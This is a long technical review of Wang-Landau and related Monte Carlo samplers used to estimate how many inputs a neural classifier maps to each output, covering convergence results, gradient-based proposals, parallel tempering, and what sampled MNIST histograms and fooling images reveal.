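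Physicists can often check the result against a second known count. Wang and Landau point out in *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models* that either the total number of configurations or the number with the lowest energy can set the normalisation constant, and the other can then test the result. For a network, the number of inputs that produce the most extreme outputs isn't known. But no occupied bin can have negative entropy, so a clearly negative value after normalisation indicates an error.

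Normalisation also requires the walk to cover the peak, which contains most of the inputs. A walk confined to a few rare outputs gives only their relative densities. Mele and colleagues took care to cover the whole range of errors when they counted weight settings.

### Accuracy on magnets

Wang and Landau tested the algorithm on Ising grids small enough for exact counts. On a 32 by 32 grid, the average relative error in ln g(E) was 0.035% after 700,000 sweeps, where a sweep is one attempted flip per spin. That is about 700 million attempted flips in a space of 10^308 configurations. Where the entropy ln g(E) is 700, close to the top of its range, a 0.035% error is about 0.25 units, which puts the count off by around 28%. This is a large error in the count itself, but it is barely visible on a plot of ln g(E) that spans hundreds of units.

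They also ran a 256 by 256 grid. They divided the energy range into 15 overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and joined the pieces of the curve by shifting them to match at the boundaries. The natural logarithm of the number of configurations on this grid is 45,426, about ten times the figure for MNIST images, so the size of an input space doesn't by itself prevent the method from working.

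Researchers still use much the same settings. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Lattice Thermodynamics* (2026) starts ln f at 1, requires 90% flatness and stops when ln f reaches 10^−8. For the much harder task of sorting a network's weight settings by accuracy, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* stops at 2^−17, or about 8 × 10^−6. It also tunes the size of the proposed changes. Flipping three to nine of at least 76,000 weights at a time gave an acceptance rate of about 40%.

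### Why the error stops falling

The proof that Metropolis sampling works assumes fixed weights, whereas the Wang-Landau algorithm changes its weights at every step. Each move depends on the whole history of the walk, so the sequence of inputs isn't a Markov chain, as *Partition Function Estimation Using Analog Quantum Processors* (2025) notes. Wang and Landau acknowledged that detailed balance holds only to an accuracy proportional to ln f. They expected the error in the density of states to shrink in the same proportion.

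The error in S shrinks more slowly than ln f. Lee, Okabe and Landau, in *Convergence and Refinement of the Wang-Landau Algorithm*, found that while ln f stays fixed, the unevenness of the visit histogram settles at a level proportional to 1/√(ln f). Each visit adds ln f to S, so the unevenness in S is proportional to ln f × 1/√(ln f) = √(ln f). To halve the error, ln f has to fall to a quarter of its value.

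Repeated halving has another problem, which Belardinelli and Pereyra, in *Wang-Landau algorithm*, explain with a simple sum. Suppose that each stage makes M visits to a bin. From the stage with ln f = 2^−k onwards, all the remaining corrections to that bin add up to

M × (2^−k + 2^−(k+1) + 2^−(k+2) + …) = 2M × 2^−k

The total is finite, so S settles on values that partly reflect the walk's early random moves. Running the program longer can't remove the remaining error. On an 8 by 8 Ising grid, Belardinelli and Pereyra saw the error level off for every flatness requirement they tried, from 70% to 99%. *On the non-convergence of the Wang-Landau algorithms with multiple random walkers* (2016) reports that, with 80% flatness, the error on such a grid levels off at about 140,000 Monte Carlo steps.

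Belardinelli and Pereyra's *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states* fixes this by reducing ln f more slowly. Let t be the number of attempted moves divided by the number of bins. The program halves ln f as before, each time the walk has visited every bin, until ln f would fall below 1/t, and then sets ln f = 1/t from that point on. The corrections still shrink to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so S can always move far enough to correct an earlier mistake. In their tests, the error fell in proportion to 1/√t. The error levelled off when ln f shrank faster than 1/t, and reaching the same accuracy took longer when ln f shrank more slowly.

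A proof by Fort, Jourdain and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence of the Wang-Landau algorithm*, supports this. They study a version in which the corrections γ₁, γ₂, … follow a schedule set in advance, and show that the estimated shares converge to the true ones with probability 1 if

γₙ → 0, Σ γₙ = ∞ and Σ γₙ² < ∞

The corrections must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum diverges. Among schedules of the form γₙ = a/n, where n counts moves, Fort and colleagues find that the error is smallest when a equals the number of bins. This is the 1/t rule, since t is n divided by the number of bins. Belardinelli and Pereyra had already found the same constant by experiment.

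Not all recent studies use the 1/t rule. *Kinetic Flat-Histogram Simulations of Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Processes* (2025) still describes the levelling-off as a common problem, and the two 2026 studies whose settings appear above both use plain halving. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) does use the 1/t rule, to count the ways of selecting 15 neurons from a network by an energy-like score. For a histogram that spans thousands of units, a leftover error of a fraction of a unit is minor compared with missing part of the output range.

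### Outputs that the walk never reaches

The convergence proofs have conditions that a trained network may not meet. In *The Wang-Landau algorithm reaches the flat histogram criterion in finite time*, Jacob and Ryder (2011) show that, under their assumptions, a run always passes its flatness check eventually if the program adds a fixed amount to the logarithmic penalty, as the steps above do. A variant that looks nearly identical can fail when the user wants unequal visits. For two bins with targets of 80% and 20% and a correction size of 1, their formula gives a long-run split of about 84% to 16%, so a check with a tolerance of two percentage points would never pass.

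One assumption is that no bin is empty, because the walk can never visit an empty bin and the histogram then never becomes flat. For a magnet, the possible energies are usually known. For a network, the program can limit the flatness check to bins that the walk has already visited, but the result then doesn't cover the other bins, and the histogram may be flat over only a small part of the output range.

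Jacob and Ryder, like Fort and colleagues, also assume that a single proposal can lead from any input to any other with at least some minimum probability. Flipping one pixel at a time doesn't satisfy this assumption, although both groups expect it can be relaxed. Proposing a new random image at each step does satisfy it, but the guarantee is then nearly useless. With these proposals, Fort and colleagues' bound on the distance from the target distribution after n steps is 2(1 − p)^n, where p is the share of inputs in the rarest bin. The 1/p problem remains because a walk that proposes random images finds rare bins no faster than random sampling does.

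Small steps avoid that problem only if the walk can reach further bins by taking them. Suppose that some images of static and some handwritten digits both have a logit of 5, and that small changes can raise the logit further only from the digits. A walk that enters this bin through the static may take impractically long to find the digits, even with perfect weights, because the penalties equalise visits between bins but don't help the walk move within a bin.

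One response is to train a second network to make better proposals. Weigel and colleagues tried this on the Potts model. Their first network generated whole configurations from scratch, one site at a time, but it couldn't cover a broad range of energies and performed very badly on larger grids. It also showed signs of forgetting what it had learned earlier. Their second network compresses the current configuration and reconstructs it imperfectly, which gives a proposal that resembles the original. Such proposals aren't symmetric, so the acceptance rule needs a correction. If q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, the rule becomes

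min(1, e^(S(z) − S(z′)) × q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x))

A move that the network proposes more readily than its reverse then has a lower chance of acceptance, which restores the balance.

This version did cover the range, but it took 52 hours on a graphics processor, while the conventional method took 3.5 hours on an ordinary processor. It also tended to produce only a few kinds of configuration. Weigel and colleagues report that a hybrid of learned and conventional moves is faster, and conclude that the learned method isn't yet competitive by itself.

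Liu and colleagues' walk got stuck near the peak when it proposed random pixel changes. They kept the Wang-Landau weights but used the classifier's gradients to choose the proposals, because these indicate which pixels would change the logit.

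## Using gradients to reach rare outputs

Before turning to gradients, Liu and colleagues tried the ordinary Wang-Landau algorithm on a small convolutional network that separates MNIST 0s from 1s. At each step, their program picked one pixel at random and proposed a random new grey level for it. The same program had worked on a 16 by 16 Ising model. On the network, it ran for about ten days and 60 million steps but covered only logits from around −55 to −53. Most random images have logits near −55, while the handwritten test digits have logits between −20 and 12.

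### Why random changes leave the walk in static

Liu and colleagues attribute the sampler's difficulty in reaching rare outputs to its random proposals. Training pushes a network to give strongly positive or negative logits to images with structure, and random changes to static almost never produce structure.

Heavier penalties wouldn't have helped. An unvisited bin has an estimated entropy of 0, so the walk accepts every proposal that leads to one. Therefore, no proposal in the 60 million steps can have led outside the range the walk covered.

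The width of the bins probably contributed. Every input in a bin has the same weight, so inside a bin the walk moves as it would under uniform sampling and spends nearly all its time at the end where inputs are more common. For the 100-pixel counter, with one bin for each number of white pixels, the walk crosses the whole range in about 45,000 steps. If one bin held every image with 50 to 74 white pixels, only about one in a million of its images would have 74, and the walk would need around four million steps to leave that bin at the top.

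The network's bins were one logit wide. Liu and colleagues estimate that inputs with a logit of −20 are e^2000 times rarer than those at the peak, so entropy falls by an average of 57 units per bin. Even if it fell half as fast, the walk would need over a trillion steps to cross one bin by chance. Entropy presumably falls more slowly near the peak, which would explain how the walk got as far as −53. Narrower bins might therefore have helped the plain algorithm too, but the comparison uses the same width for both methods.

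### Gibbs-with-Gradients

*Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) introduced the better proposals in a sampler called Gibbs-with-Gradients. It improves on Gibbs sampling, which redraws one pixel at a time given all the others. On images of digits, Gibbs sampling spends most of its updates on background pixels that almost never change. The pixels likely to change lie along the edges of the digit, which are in different places in different images.

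Write U(x) for the logarithm of the weight w(x) that the walk gives to image x. An ideal sampler would look at every image x′ that differs from x in one pixel and propose it with probability

q(x′ | x) ∝ exp((U(x′) − U(x)) / 2)

This favours changes that raise the weight. The division by 2 keeps the reverse move from becoming too improbable. Because these proposals aren't symmetric, the acceptance rule needs the correction from the previous section:

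min(1, e^(U(x′) − U(x)) × q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x))

Let K(x) be the sum of exp((U(x′) − U(x)) / 2) over all neighbours x′ of x. When we substitute q into the rule, the exponentials cancel and the acceptance probability becomes min(1, K(x) / K(x′)). Neighbouring images usually have similar values of K, so the walk accepts most proposals. Without the division by 2, a move that multiplied the weight by 100 would have an acceptance probability of only about 1/100, because the walk would so rarely propose the reverse move.

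The ideal sampler is too expensive for a network. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 255 alternative grey levels each, which makes 199,920 neighbours, and the program would have to run the network on all of them at every step. Grathwohl and colleagues estimate the differences from the gradient instead. The gradient is the list of U's derivatives with respect to every input number, and one backward pass through the network gives the whole list. For a black-or-white pixel xᵢ, coded as 0 or 1, the estimated effect of flipping it is

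dᵢ = (1 − 2xᵢ) × ∂U/∂xᵢ

The bracket is 1 for a black pixel and −1 for a white one, since the flip raises the first and lowers the second. For grey levels, the program codes each pixel as 256 switches, of which exactly one is on. Changing pixel i from level c to level v turns one switch off and another on, so the estimate is

dᵢᵥ = ∂U/∂xᵢᵥ − ∂U/∂xᵢ꜀

The sampler then proposes a change with probability proportional to e^(d/2). If an image had only three possible changes, with estimated effects on U of 4, 0 and −4, the sampler would propose them with probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%.

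These estimates can be wrong, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change and replacing a grey level is a large one. But the acceptance rule uses the true value of U at the proposed image, so bad estimates slow the walk down without changing the distribution it samples.

Grathwohl and colleagues also prove a limit on the slowdown. If L bounds how fast the gradient of U can change, and D is the largest distance between x and a proposed image, each step has at least

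c = e^(−LD²/2)

times the efficiency of an ideal step, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the sampler. In their example, an Ising model with weak connections, c is 0.67 for a grid of any size, while the saving in computation grows with the number of spins. A trained network can have a much larger L. With L = 100 and D = 1, c would be e^(−50), and the theorem would promise practically nothing.

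The gradient can also be useless. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022), in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, give an example with a single variable x that is either −1 or 1 and U(x) = 2ε sin(πx/2). U is −2ε at x = −1 and 2ε at x = 1, but its derivative is 0 at both points, so the gradient can't be used to tell them apart. Ordinary training doesn't prevent a network from behaving like this between neighbouring grey levels, although a network that responds smoothly to brightness won't.

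### The gradient-based Wang-Landau algorithm

Liu and colleagues put these proposals into the Wang-Landau algorithm. The Wang-Landau weight of an image with logit z is e^(−S(z)), so

U(x) = −S(f(x))

S is a list with one number per bin. As a function of z it is a staircase, whose slope is 0 on every step, so its gradient is useless as it stands. Liu and colleagues therefore interpolate between the bins to get a sloping curve. The chain rule then gives the derivative of U with respect to any input number:

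∂U/∂xᵢᵥ = −S′(z) × ∂f/∂xᵢᵥ

The second factor comes from a backward pass through the classifier and shows how each pixel affects the logit. The first factor is the same for all pixels, and its sign determines which way the walk tends to move the logit. Where S falls as z rises, −S′ is positive and the walk favours changes that raise the logit. On the other side of a peak in S, the walk favours changes that lower the logit.

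Suppose S falls by 57 per logit. A change that should raise the logit by 0.1 then has an estimated effect of 5.7 on U. Compared with a change that has no effect, the sampler is about 17 times (e^2.85) as likely to propose this one, and about 17 times less likely to propose one that should lower the logit by 0.1.

The whole algorithm runs as follows.

1. Set up 400 bins of width 1, covering logits from −300 to 100. Set S and the visit counts H to 0 in all of them.
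2. Start from an image in the test set.
3. Interpolate S, compute the gradient of −S(f(x)), and use it to propose a change to one pixel.
4. Run the network on the new image to get its logit. Accept or reject the change by the corrected rule above, with U(x) = −S(f(x)).
5. Update S and H in the bin where the walk now is, as in the plain algorithm.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until H is flat. Then halve the correction and reset H as before, and begin the next iteration from another test image.

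H passes the flatness check if its largest and smallest counts differ by less than its average count. This is looser than Wang and Landau's 80% rule. With an average of 1,000 visits, counts from 600 to 1,500 would pass, whereas the 80% rule requires every count to be at least 800. The check can't have included empty bins, because the smallest count would then be 0 and the largest would have to be below the average, which is impossible. The range of −300 to 100 came from the outputs of a larger network, ResNet-18, and most of the 400 bins stayed empty for the small network.

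On the small network, the walk went from the peak near −55 to positive logits during the first iteration, and within two iterations it had covered the range from −55 to 18. Liu and colleagues don't report the number of steps or the running time for this version, so we can't calculate a speed-up factor over the plain algorithm. The starting point also matters, because a walk that begins at a test image is already among the rare outputs and doesn't have to reach them from static. The walk did go beyond the test images, none of which had a logit above about 12.

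They checked the algorithm against full enumeration on the classifier of 5 by 5 black-and-white images, and the two histograms matched almost exactly. This is good evidence that the program is correct, but it gives little indication of how well the walk explores the far larger space of MNIST images.

ResNet-18 was harder to sample. The first iteration covered logits from about −220 to −33 and stopped where entropy dropped sharply. Liu and colleagues then ran the sampler separately on logits from −30 to 20, where the test images lie. That run was still converging when they published, and they drew no conclusions about entropy differences for this network.

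They also acknowledge having no proof that the combined algorithm converges. The Wang-Landau proofs in the previous section allow the weights to change but assume a fixed proposal rule, whereas here every update to S also changes the proposals. One safeguard would be to freeze S at the end and continue the walk. With S fixed, it is an ordinary Metropolis walk with corrected acceptance probabilities, and the multicanonical formula, which adds ln H to S, can then repair errors in any bins the walk visits often enough.

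### Changing many pixels in one step

Gibbs-with-Gradients changes one pixel per step, and an image of static differs from a digit in hundreds of pixels. When Liu and colleagues sampled images from each range of logits, they left 50,000 pixel changes between consecutive samples to keep them from resembling each other.

The discrete Langevin proposal, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, can change every pixel at once. It adapts the Langevin algorithm for continuous variables, which takes a step along the gradient and adds random noise. For each pixel i, it draws a new value v with probability

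qᵢ(v | x) ∝ exp(½ × ∂U/∂xᵢ × (v − xᵢ) − (v − xᵢ)² / (2α))

The first term favours changes that raise U, and the second penalises large changes, with the step size α setting the strength of the penalty. For black-or-white pixels with a derivative of 0, α = 0.2 gives each pixel an 8% chance of flipping, so about 60 of 784 pixels change per step, compared with about five when α = 0.1.

Once the gradient is known, the pixels are independent in the formula, so the program doesn't have to compare every possible image. It draws the 784 pixel values in parallel and multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of the whole proposal, which the acceptance rule requires.

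On a 5 by 5 Ising model with α = 0.6, Zhang and colleagues report that their Langevin sampler changed an average of six spins per step, with an acceptance rate of 52%. A version of Gibbs-with-Gradients that can change up to six spins per step had an acceptance rate of 43% and needed six times as much computation, because it computes a new gradient for each spin. Changing several variables at once matters even more for text, where replacing one word often spoils a sentence but replacing two would keep it intact. When the samplers filled in missing words using the language model BERT, the Langevin versions produced more varied sentences than Gibbs-with-Gradients, at a similar quality.

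Some users skip the acceptance step to save time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks to zero with the step size when U is quadratic, but an error can remain for other functions. A histogram of entropies needs the acceptance step, since even a small bias in each step could distort the ratio between the frequencies of a common output and a very rare one.

In later experiments on image classifiers, Liu and colleagues used the discrete Langevin proposal but, as a shortcut, replaced −S′(z), the slope that sets the direction of the walk, with a number β that they chose. They used the same β for the proposal and its reverse. In one version, they drew β at random from a range of positive and negative values. This is sound because the acceptance rule balances forward and reverse moves for any fixed β, and a random choice among balanced rules is also balanced.

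Their other version repeatedly moves the walk up to the highest known logit and back down to the lowest. It sets β to 0.1 in any bin that still needs visits, which keeps the walk nearby. Here β depends on where the walk is and where it has been, so the reverse move might have used a different β. The argument for the random version doesn't cover this, and Liu and colleagues call the changes heuristic.

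### Parallel tempering with histogram reweighting

For language models, the group gave up flat histograms. In *Model-diff*, Liu and colleagues use parallel tempering with histogram reweighting, a pair of techniques that physicists developed in the 1980s and 1990s. The output z is now the negative log-likelihood of a text. Several walks run side by side, each with its own fixed temperature T, and each gives a text the weight

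w(x) = e^(−z/T)

A cold walk, with a small T, stays among texts to which the model assigns high probability, and by itself it could produce only variations of one sentence for its whole run. A hot walk accepts less likely texts and moves more freely.

Swaps between walks prevent this. Every so often, the program proposes that two walks exchange their current texts. If the walks have temperatures T₁ and T₂ and their texts have outputs z₁ and z₂, it accepts the exchange with probability

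min(1, e^((1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(z₁ − z₂)))

This is the Metropolis rule applied to the pair, since the exponential is the combined weight after the exchange divided by the combined weight before it. With temperatures of 0.02 and 0.025, for example, 1/T₁ − 1/T₂ is 10. The exchange then always happens if the hot walk's text has a lower z than the cold walk's, and happens with probability e^(−1), or about 37%, if its z is 0.1 higher. These exchanges keep giving the cold walks new starting points from the hot ones.

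None of these walks visits outputs in proportion to how many inputs have them. A walk at temperature T visits the bin at z in proportion to ρ(z) e^(−z/T), and reweighting divides out the known factor:

S(z) = ln H(z) + z/T + constant

We can check this on the 100-pixel counter, using the previous section's walk, which weights images with k white pixels by 9^k. In a million steps, the walk visits images with 90 white pixels about 132,000 times and images with 95 about 34,000 times, a ratio of 0.257. Dividing by 9^5, the ratio of the weights, gives 4.35 × 10^−6. This matches the ratio of the true counts, which are 17.3 trillion images with 90 white pixels and 75 million with 95.

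Each walk gives a usable estimate only for the outputs that it visits often, so the standard method combines them all. If walk k has temperature T_k, takes N_k steps and visits the bin at z H_k(z) times, then

ρ(z) = Σ H_k(z) / Σ (N_k e^(−z/T_k) / Z_k), where Z_k = Σ ρ(z) e^(−z/T_k)

The first two sums run over the walks, and the last runs over the bins. The unknown ρ appears on both sides, so the program starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. Neighbouring walks must visit some of the same outputs, or the data can't connect their parts of the curve.

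Liu and colleagues tested the method on small language models trained to produce strings of eight digits whose sum is a multiple of 30. There are only 10^8 eight-digit strings, so the team could enumerate them all, and the sampled results closely matched the enumeration. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, without reweighting, didn't match the enumeration because such sampling favours texts with low negative log-likelihoods.

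### Cost, parallel running and range

No published experiment tests both methods on the same network, so a comparison has to rely on how they work and on results from separate experiments.

| | Gradient-based Wang-Landau | Parallel tempering with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | change after every step | fixed within each walk |
| Use of several processors | one walk per set of bins | one walk per temperature |
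| Outputs covered in published runs | logits from −55 to 18, including the peak | bands of negative log-likelihood 1 or 2 units wide, away from the peak |
| Counts obtained | absolute, once normalised | relative, within the band |

A single step can take about the same amount of computation in both methods, because both can use the same gradient proposals. Liu and colleagues estimate that parallel tempering takes about as much computation in total as generating text by sampling, plus a few hours for the calculations afterwards. The number of walks needed depends on the shape of the curve. If the slope of S steepened evenly from 0 to −60 over the 73 logits that the small classifier covers, the outputs visited by each walk would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.1 logits. Covering the whole range with enough overlap would then take a few dozen walks.

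Those walks could all run at the same time, since they interact only through occasional swaps. Wang-Landau walks are harder to run in parallel. Liu and colleagues report that two workers updating the same bins would produce incorrect counts, so they used only one worker. Physicists avoid this problem by giving each walk its own window of outputs, as Wang and Landau did, but a walk can't start until someone finds an input whose output falls in its window.

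Parallel tempering is also more compatible with machine learning software, which Liu and colleagues cite as an advantage. Most samplers for discrete inputs are designed for a fixed target of the form e^(−z/T), so a new sampler can replace an old one within parallel tempering without other changes.

Its drawback is that some outputs may be out of reach at every temperature. A walk at temperature T visits outputs in proportion to e^(S(z) − z/T), so it concentrates around peaks in the exponent. Where S curves upwards, the exponent can have a valley but never a peak, so walks gather on either side and seldom cross. The Potts model in the previous section has such a gap, and the sharp drop that Liu and colleagues found in ResNet-18 could cause one too. Wang-Landau weights remove the valley as the estimate of S approaches the true entropy, although the walk still needs a chain of small changes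 that leads across.

The published runs of parallel tempering leave out most of the output range. For GPT-2 with texts of 25 tokens, Liu and colleagues sampled negative log-likelihoods from 2 to 4, using temperatures from 0.01 to about 0.056. For texts of 100 tokens they sampled 4 to 5, and for two Llama models with seven billion weights each, 3.5 to 4.5. They chose these ranges because the texts in them are often readable. Almost all token sequences are gibberish and have much higher values, so the runs show the relative numbers of texts at different values within the sampled ranges, but not what share of all sequences those texts make up. Finding that share would require a chain of overlapping walks at higher temperatures that reached the peak of the distribution.

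### Samplers from 2025 and 2026

Recent samplers still build on these two kinds of proposal. *Gradient GA* (2025) uses the discrete Langevin proposal to design drug molecules, which requires finding good candidates but not counting them.

*Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) is closer to the Wang-Landau idea. It alters the target distribution to push the walk away from what it has already sampled. It stores a fixed-size summary of the walk's history instead of a histogram with a bin for each output. It works with Gibbs-with-Gradients and the discrete Langevin proposal, and it needs no extra gradient evaluations, though some versions require an extra calculation with second derivatives.

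A sampler like this could reduce the time a walk spends on near-copies of the same image or text, which would help most at the cold end of parallel tempering. The samples would still have to cover every output between the rare ones and the peak. The sampler also draws from a distribution chosen in advance and doesn't estimate ρ(z), so its samples would still need reweighting to produce counts.

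## What the histograms of digit classifiers showed

None of the three classifiers that Liu and colleagues sampled produced the histogram they had sketched in advance, which had a tall peak at 0 and a lower peak on each side.

| | Small network, toy images | Small network, MNIST | ResNet-18, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 2^25 | 256^784 | 256^784 |
| Test accuracy | 99.7% | 97.8% | 100% |
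| Main peak | around −5 | around −55 | not established |
| Logits reached | about −30 to 20 | −55 to 18 | −220 to −33, then −30 to 20 in a separate run |
| State of the estimate | matches full enumeration | impossible magnitudes | unconverged |

All three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and respond to a local pattern wherever it occurs. ResNet-18 is a standard design with 18 layers, while the small networks have only a few. An accuracy of 97.8%, or about 46 mistakes on the 2,115 test images, is poor for telling 0s from 1s. A plain network with one hidden layer, which Liu and colleagues trained for a follow-up study, makes about one mistake.

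### One peak, far from zero

On the toy images, the peak covers almost the whole range of outputs and leans towards "0". The images in each bin make sense. Those with logits above 0 tend to have white pixels in the centre, like a shrunken 1, and those with logits between −30 and −20 have a black centre, like the hole in a 0.

The histogram for the small MNIST network peaks at its left edge, near a logit of −55, and falls steadily until 18. The test images have logits between −20 and 12, so no test image produces the most common outputs. At a logit of −55, the network gives an image a probability of about 10^−24 of being a 1, compared with about 2 × 10^−9 at −20, the lowest logit in the test set. The network therefore classifies ordinary static as a 0 more confidently than it does any handwritten 0 in the test set.

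In hindsight, there was little reason to expect a peak at 0, the undecided value, because training had never included static and so nothing had pushed its logit towards 0. The side peaks were doubtful too, because they would require a range of logits between static and digits that hardly any images have. If single pixels have small effects, changing static into a digit one pixel at a time moves the logit through all the values in between. The half-converted images are far more numerous than the finished ones, because their remaining pixels can still take any value.

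Why static ends up on the "0" side is less clear. Liu and colleagues conjecture that it resembles 0s more than 1s, and they give average distances from static of 0.312 for 0s and 0.324 for 1s. These figures fit the mean squared difference per pixel, with black as 0 and white as 1. For a pixel of brightness x and a random grey level, that difference averages

1/3 − x(1 − x)

The mean squared difference between a black or white pixel and a uniformly random one is exactly 1/3. An all-black image, a sharp-edged 0 and a sharp-edged 1 are therefore equally far from static. Real 0s are closer to static than real 1s only because their longer outlines contain more grey pixels. This seems a weak explanation for a difference of at least 35 logits between typical static and every test digit.

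The network's design suggests a better explanation. The network averages its filter responses over the whole image before computing the logit, so the logit is in effect an average of scores for small patches. A handwritten 1 leaves more of the image empty than a 0 does, so a network could separate most of the digits by giving black patches high scores and other patches low ones. Static has no black patches, so its logit would be far below those of the 0s. Nobody has reported testing this, but it would be easy to do with an all-black image, which should get one of the highest logits if the explanation is right.

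### Black backgrounds and no digits

The sampled images fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues divided the logits into groups of width five and drew 200 images from each. They inspected the groups at the two ends of the range from −30 to 18 and saw more images with black backgrounds as the logit rose. They found no recognisable digits, even at logits that real test digits receive.

The sampler had a fair chance of finding digits, because each iteration started from a test image and the sampler made 50,000 changes between saved images, or about 64 per pixel. If digits had made up a large share of the images at those logits, the sampler should have kept finding them, but instead the digit it started with disappeared.

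Two hundred images are too few to show how rare the digits are. If 1.5% of a group were recognisable, 200 independent draws from it would have a 95% chance of including at least one recognisable image. None appeared, so the true share is probably below 1.5%, but the sample is consistent with both 1% and e^−1000.

For the follow-up study, Liu and colleagues trained another small convolutional network, with an accuracy of 97.87%, and used a modified sampler. The high-logit images again had black backgrounds and no digits. But the same sampler found recognisable 1s in a ResNet that had learned to generate images of 1s, so it is unlikely that the sampler simply can't find digits.

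### What a count adds to fooling images

Researchers already knew that networks can assign high confidence to meaningless images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved "fooling images" for AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Their program made random changes to a population of images and kept those that raised the network's confidence in some class. One version changed pixels directly, and another changed small formulas that turn a pixel's position into a colour, which gives regular patterns. The patterned images reached a median confidence of 88% across the classes, compared with 22% for the pixel images.

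The group also retrained networks with fooling images as an additional class. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning can be easily fooled* (2015) reports that this made AlexNet harder to fool, but that evolving images against a retrained MNIST network still produced many unrecognisable images with confidence scores of 99.99%.

Newer networks have the same weakness. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later designs, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a much simpler search that starts from a black image, gives a random pixel a random value in one colour channel, and keeps the change only if confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was between 97% and 99.6% on all three networks, with less than 4% of the pixels changed. Retraining on fooling images barely helped, because the search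 again reached at least 97% when given three times as many attempts.

Each fooling image proves that at least one meaningless input gets a confident answer, but it doesn't show whether such inputs are common, because the search stops at the first one it finds. The ease of a search is also a poor guide to how common they are, since a search that keeps every improvement can reach extremely rare inputs in a few thousand steps. Gupta and colleagues infer from the success of searches that start in random noise that fooling images are "abundantly present" there. But their method also quickly finds fooling images that are at least 96% black, and images that dark make up less than one part in e^770,000 of the input space for photographs of that size.

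A histogram with sampled images shows what kind of input is typical among all those that receive a given logit. For the small MNIST network, the typical input with a logit of 5 is an unreadable image with a black background. The test digits at that logit are exceptions. If all images were equally likely, an image known only to have a logit of 5 would probably not be a digit.

A few random images are enough to show that static gets logits near −55, and each of them is a fooling image for the class "0", found without any search. A sophisticated sampler is needed for logits from −20 to 12, which random draws never produce.

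Liu and colleagues conclude that a method that flags unfamiliar inputs by looking for uncertain outputs would fail to flag static, because the network's outputs are more certain for static than for real digits. This matters for a deployed system only if it receives inputs that resemble static.

### A gap larger than the input space

The preprint reports that images with a logit of 18 are e^5500 times rarer than images in the peak bin. This is impossible, because there are only about e^4347 possible images. Even if the peak bin held all of them, the bin at 18 would contain e^−1153 of an image, yet the walk visited that bin, so it must contain at least one. The reported gap of 5,500 natural-log units is therefore too large by at least 1,153, or about a fifth.

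The preprint writes the ratios as powers of e, and the algorithm keeps its entropies as natural logarithms. If the ratios were powers of 2 instead, the contradiction would disappear, because a gap of 2^5500 would fit within the input space of 2^6272 images. The abstract of the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gives no ratios and reports only that both MNIST networks map most unrecognisable images to very negative logits.

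The gap of 2,000 units that the preprint reports at a logit of −20 is possible. About three of the 784 pixels in a random image are exactly black. Images with 600 exactly black pixels, roughly as many as in a handwritten digit, are rarer than typical images by a factor of about e^2900. A network whose logit depended mainly on the amount of black could easily have a histogram that steep. But the preprint's estimate is wrong by more than a thousand units at one end, so there is little reason to trust it elsewhere.

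The curve came from the fifth iteration of the algorithm. If the corrections started at the usual value of 1, five halvings would have reduced them to about 0.03, far too small to account for an error of 1,153.

The problem is more likely to be in the walk. Setting the entropy of the top bin too low makes the walk more likely to move to that bin's images, and it should then stay there and add visits until the gap closes. The gap hadn't closed, which suggests that the walk wasn't moving freely among the images within each bin and so wasn't sampling them in their true proportions.

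### What an unconverged estimate can still show

The position of the peak doesn't depend on the faulty magnitudes. The plain Wang-Landau walk also stayed near −55, and a few hundred random images would confirm that position.

The order of distant bins is also fairly certain. For images with a logit of 10 to be more common than static, the estimate would have to be wrong by thousands of units in the opposite direction, and random draws would then produce such images all the time. The order of neighbouring bins is less certain, because the reported curve falls by an average of 75 units per bin, and an error of more than 1,000 units could hide a small rise if it is concentrated in a few bins. The absence of side peaks is therefore less certain than the main peak, although the argument from half-converted images is also evidence against side peaks.

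The sampled images are informative even if the entropy estimates are wrong, because anyone can run the network on an image and check its logit. The doubts about the walk's movement also make it uncertain whether the images are typical of their bins. The follow-up study is some evidence that they are, since a different network and a modified sampler produced the same kind of image.

The lost magnitudes would have been useful. If each background pixel of a handwritten 1 is given any of the 128 darker grey levels, and each stroke pixel any of the 128 lighter ones, the image is a noisy but readable 1. There are 128^784 such images, which is the size of the whole input space divided by e^543. If a network classified all of them as "1", at least e^3804 images would have positive logits. A much smaller total in the histogram would therefore prove, without anyone looking at an image, that the network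 rejects nearly all of these noisy 1s. The reported curve does imply this, but its scale is too unreliable to count as proof.

### ResNet-18

ResNet-18 classified every test image correctly, but its histogram is the least complete of the three. In the first run, which covered the very negative logits, Liu and colleagues found no recognisable images or obvious pattern. A separate run covered logits between −30 and 20. Its images resembled the small network's but had broader noise around their edges.

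The two runs don't overlap, so the height of one piece of the curve relative to the other is unknown. The entropy difference between static and the logits of real digits could therefore have almost any value up to 4,347. The second run also hadn't converged. Liu and colleagues left the ordinarily trained ResNet out of the MNIST comparison in their follow-up study because of these sampling problems. In the same study, they label the histogram of a ResNet that separates photographs of airplanes from photographs of cars "not converged yet".

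The published abstract's claim that ResNet-18 maps most unrecognisable images to very negative logits is better supported than the curve. It concerns most of the input space, so anyone with the model can check it in seconds by drawing random inputs.

### Why the toy check doesn't carry over

Comparing the sampler with full enumeration on the toy images can reveal programming errors, but the match doesn't show that the sampler will work on the larger MNIST problem, because much weaker methods would also have passed the test. A billion random draws would hit each of the 34 million toy images about 30 times on average and give a nearly perfect histogram, yet random draws are hopeless for estimating the tails of the MNIST histogram.

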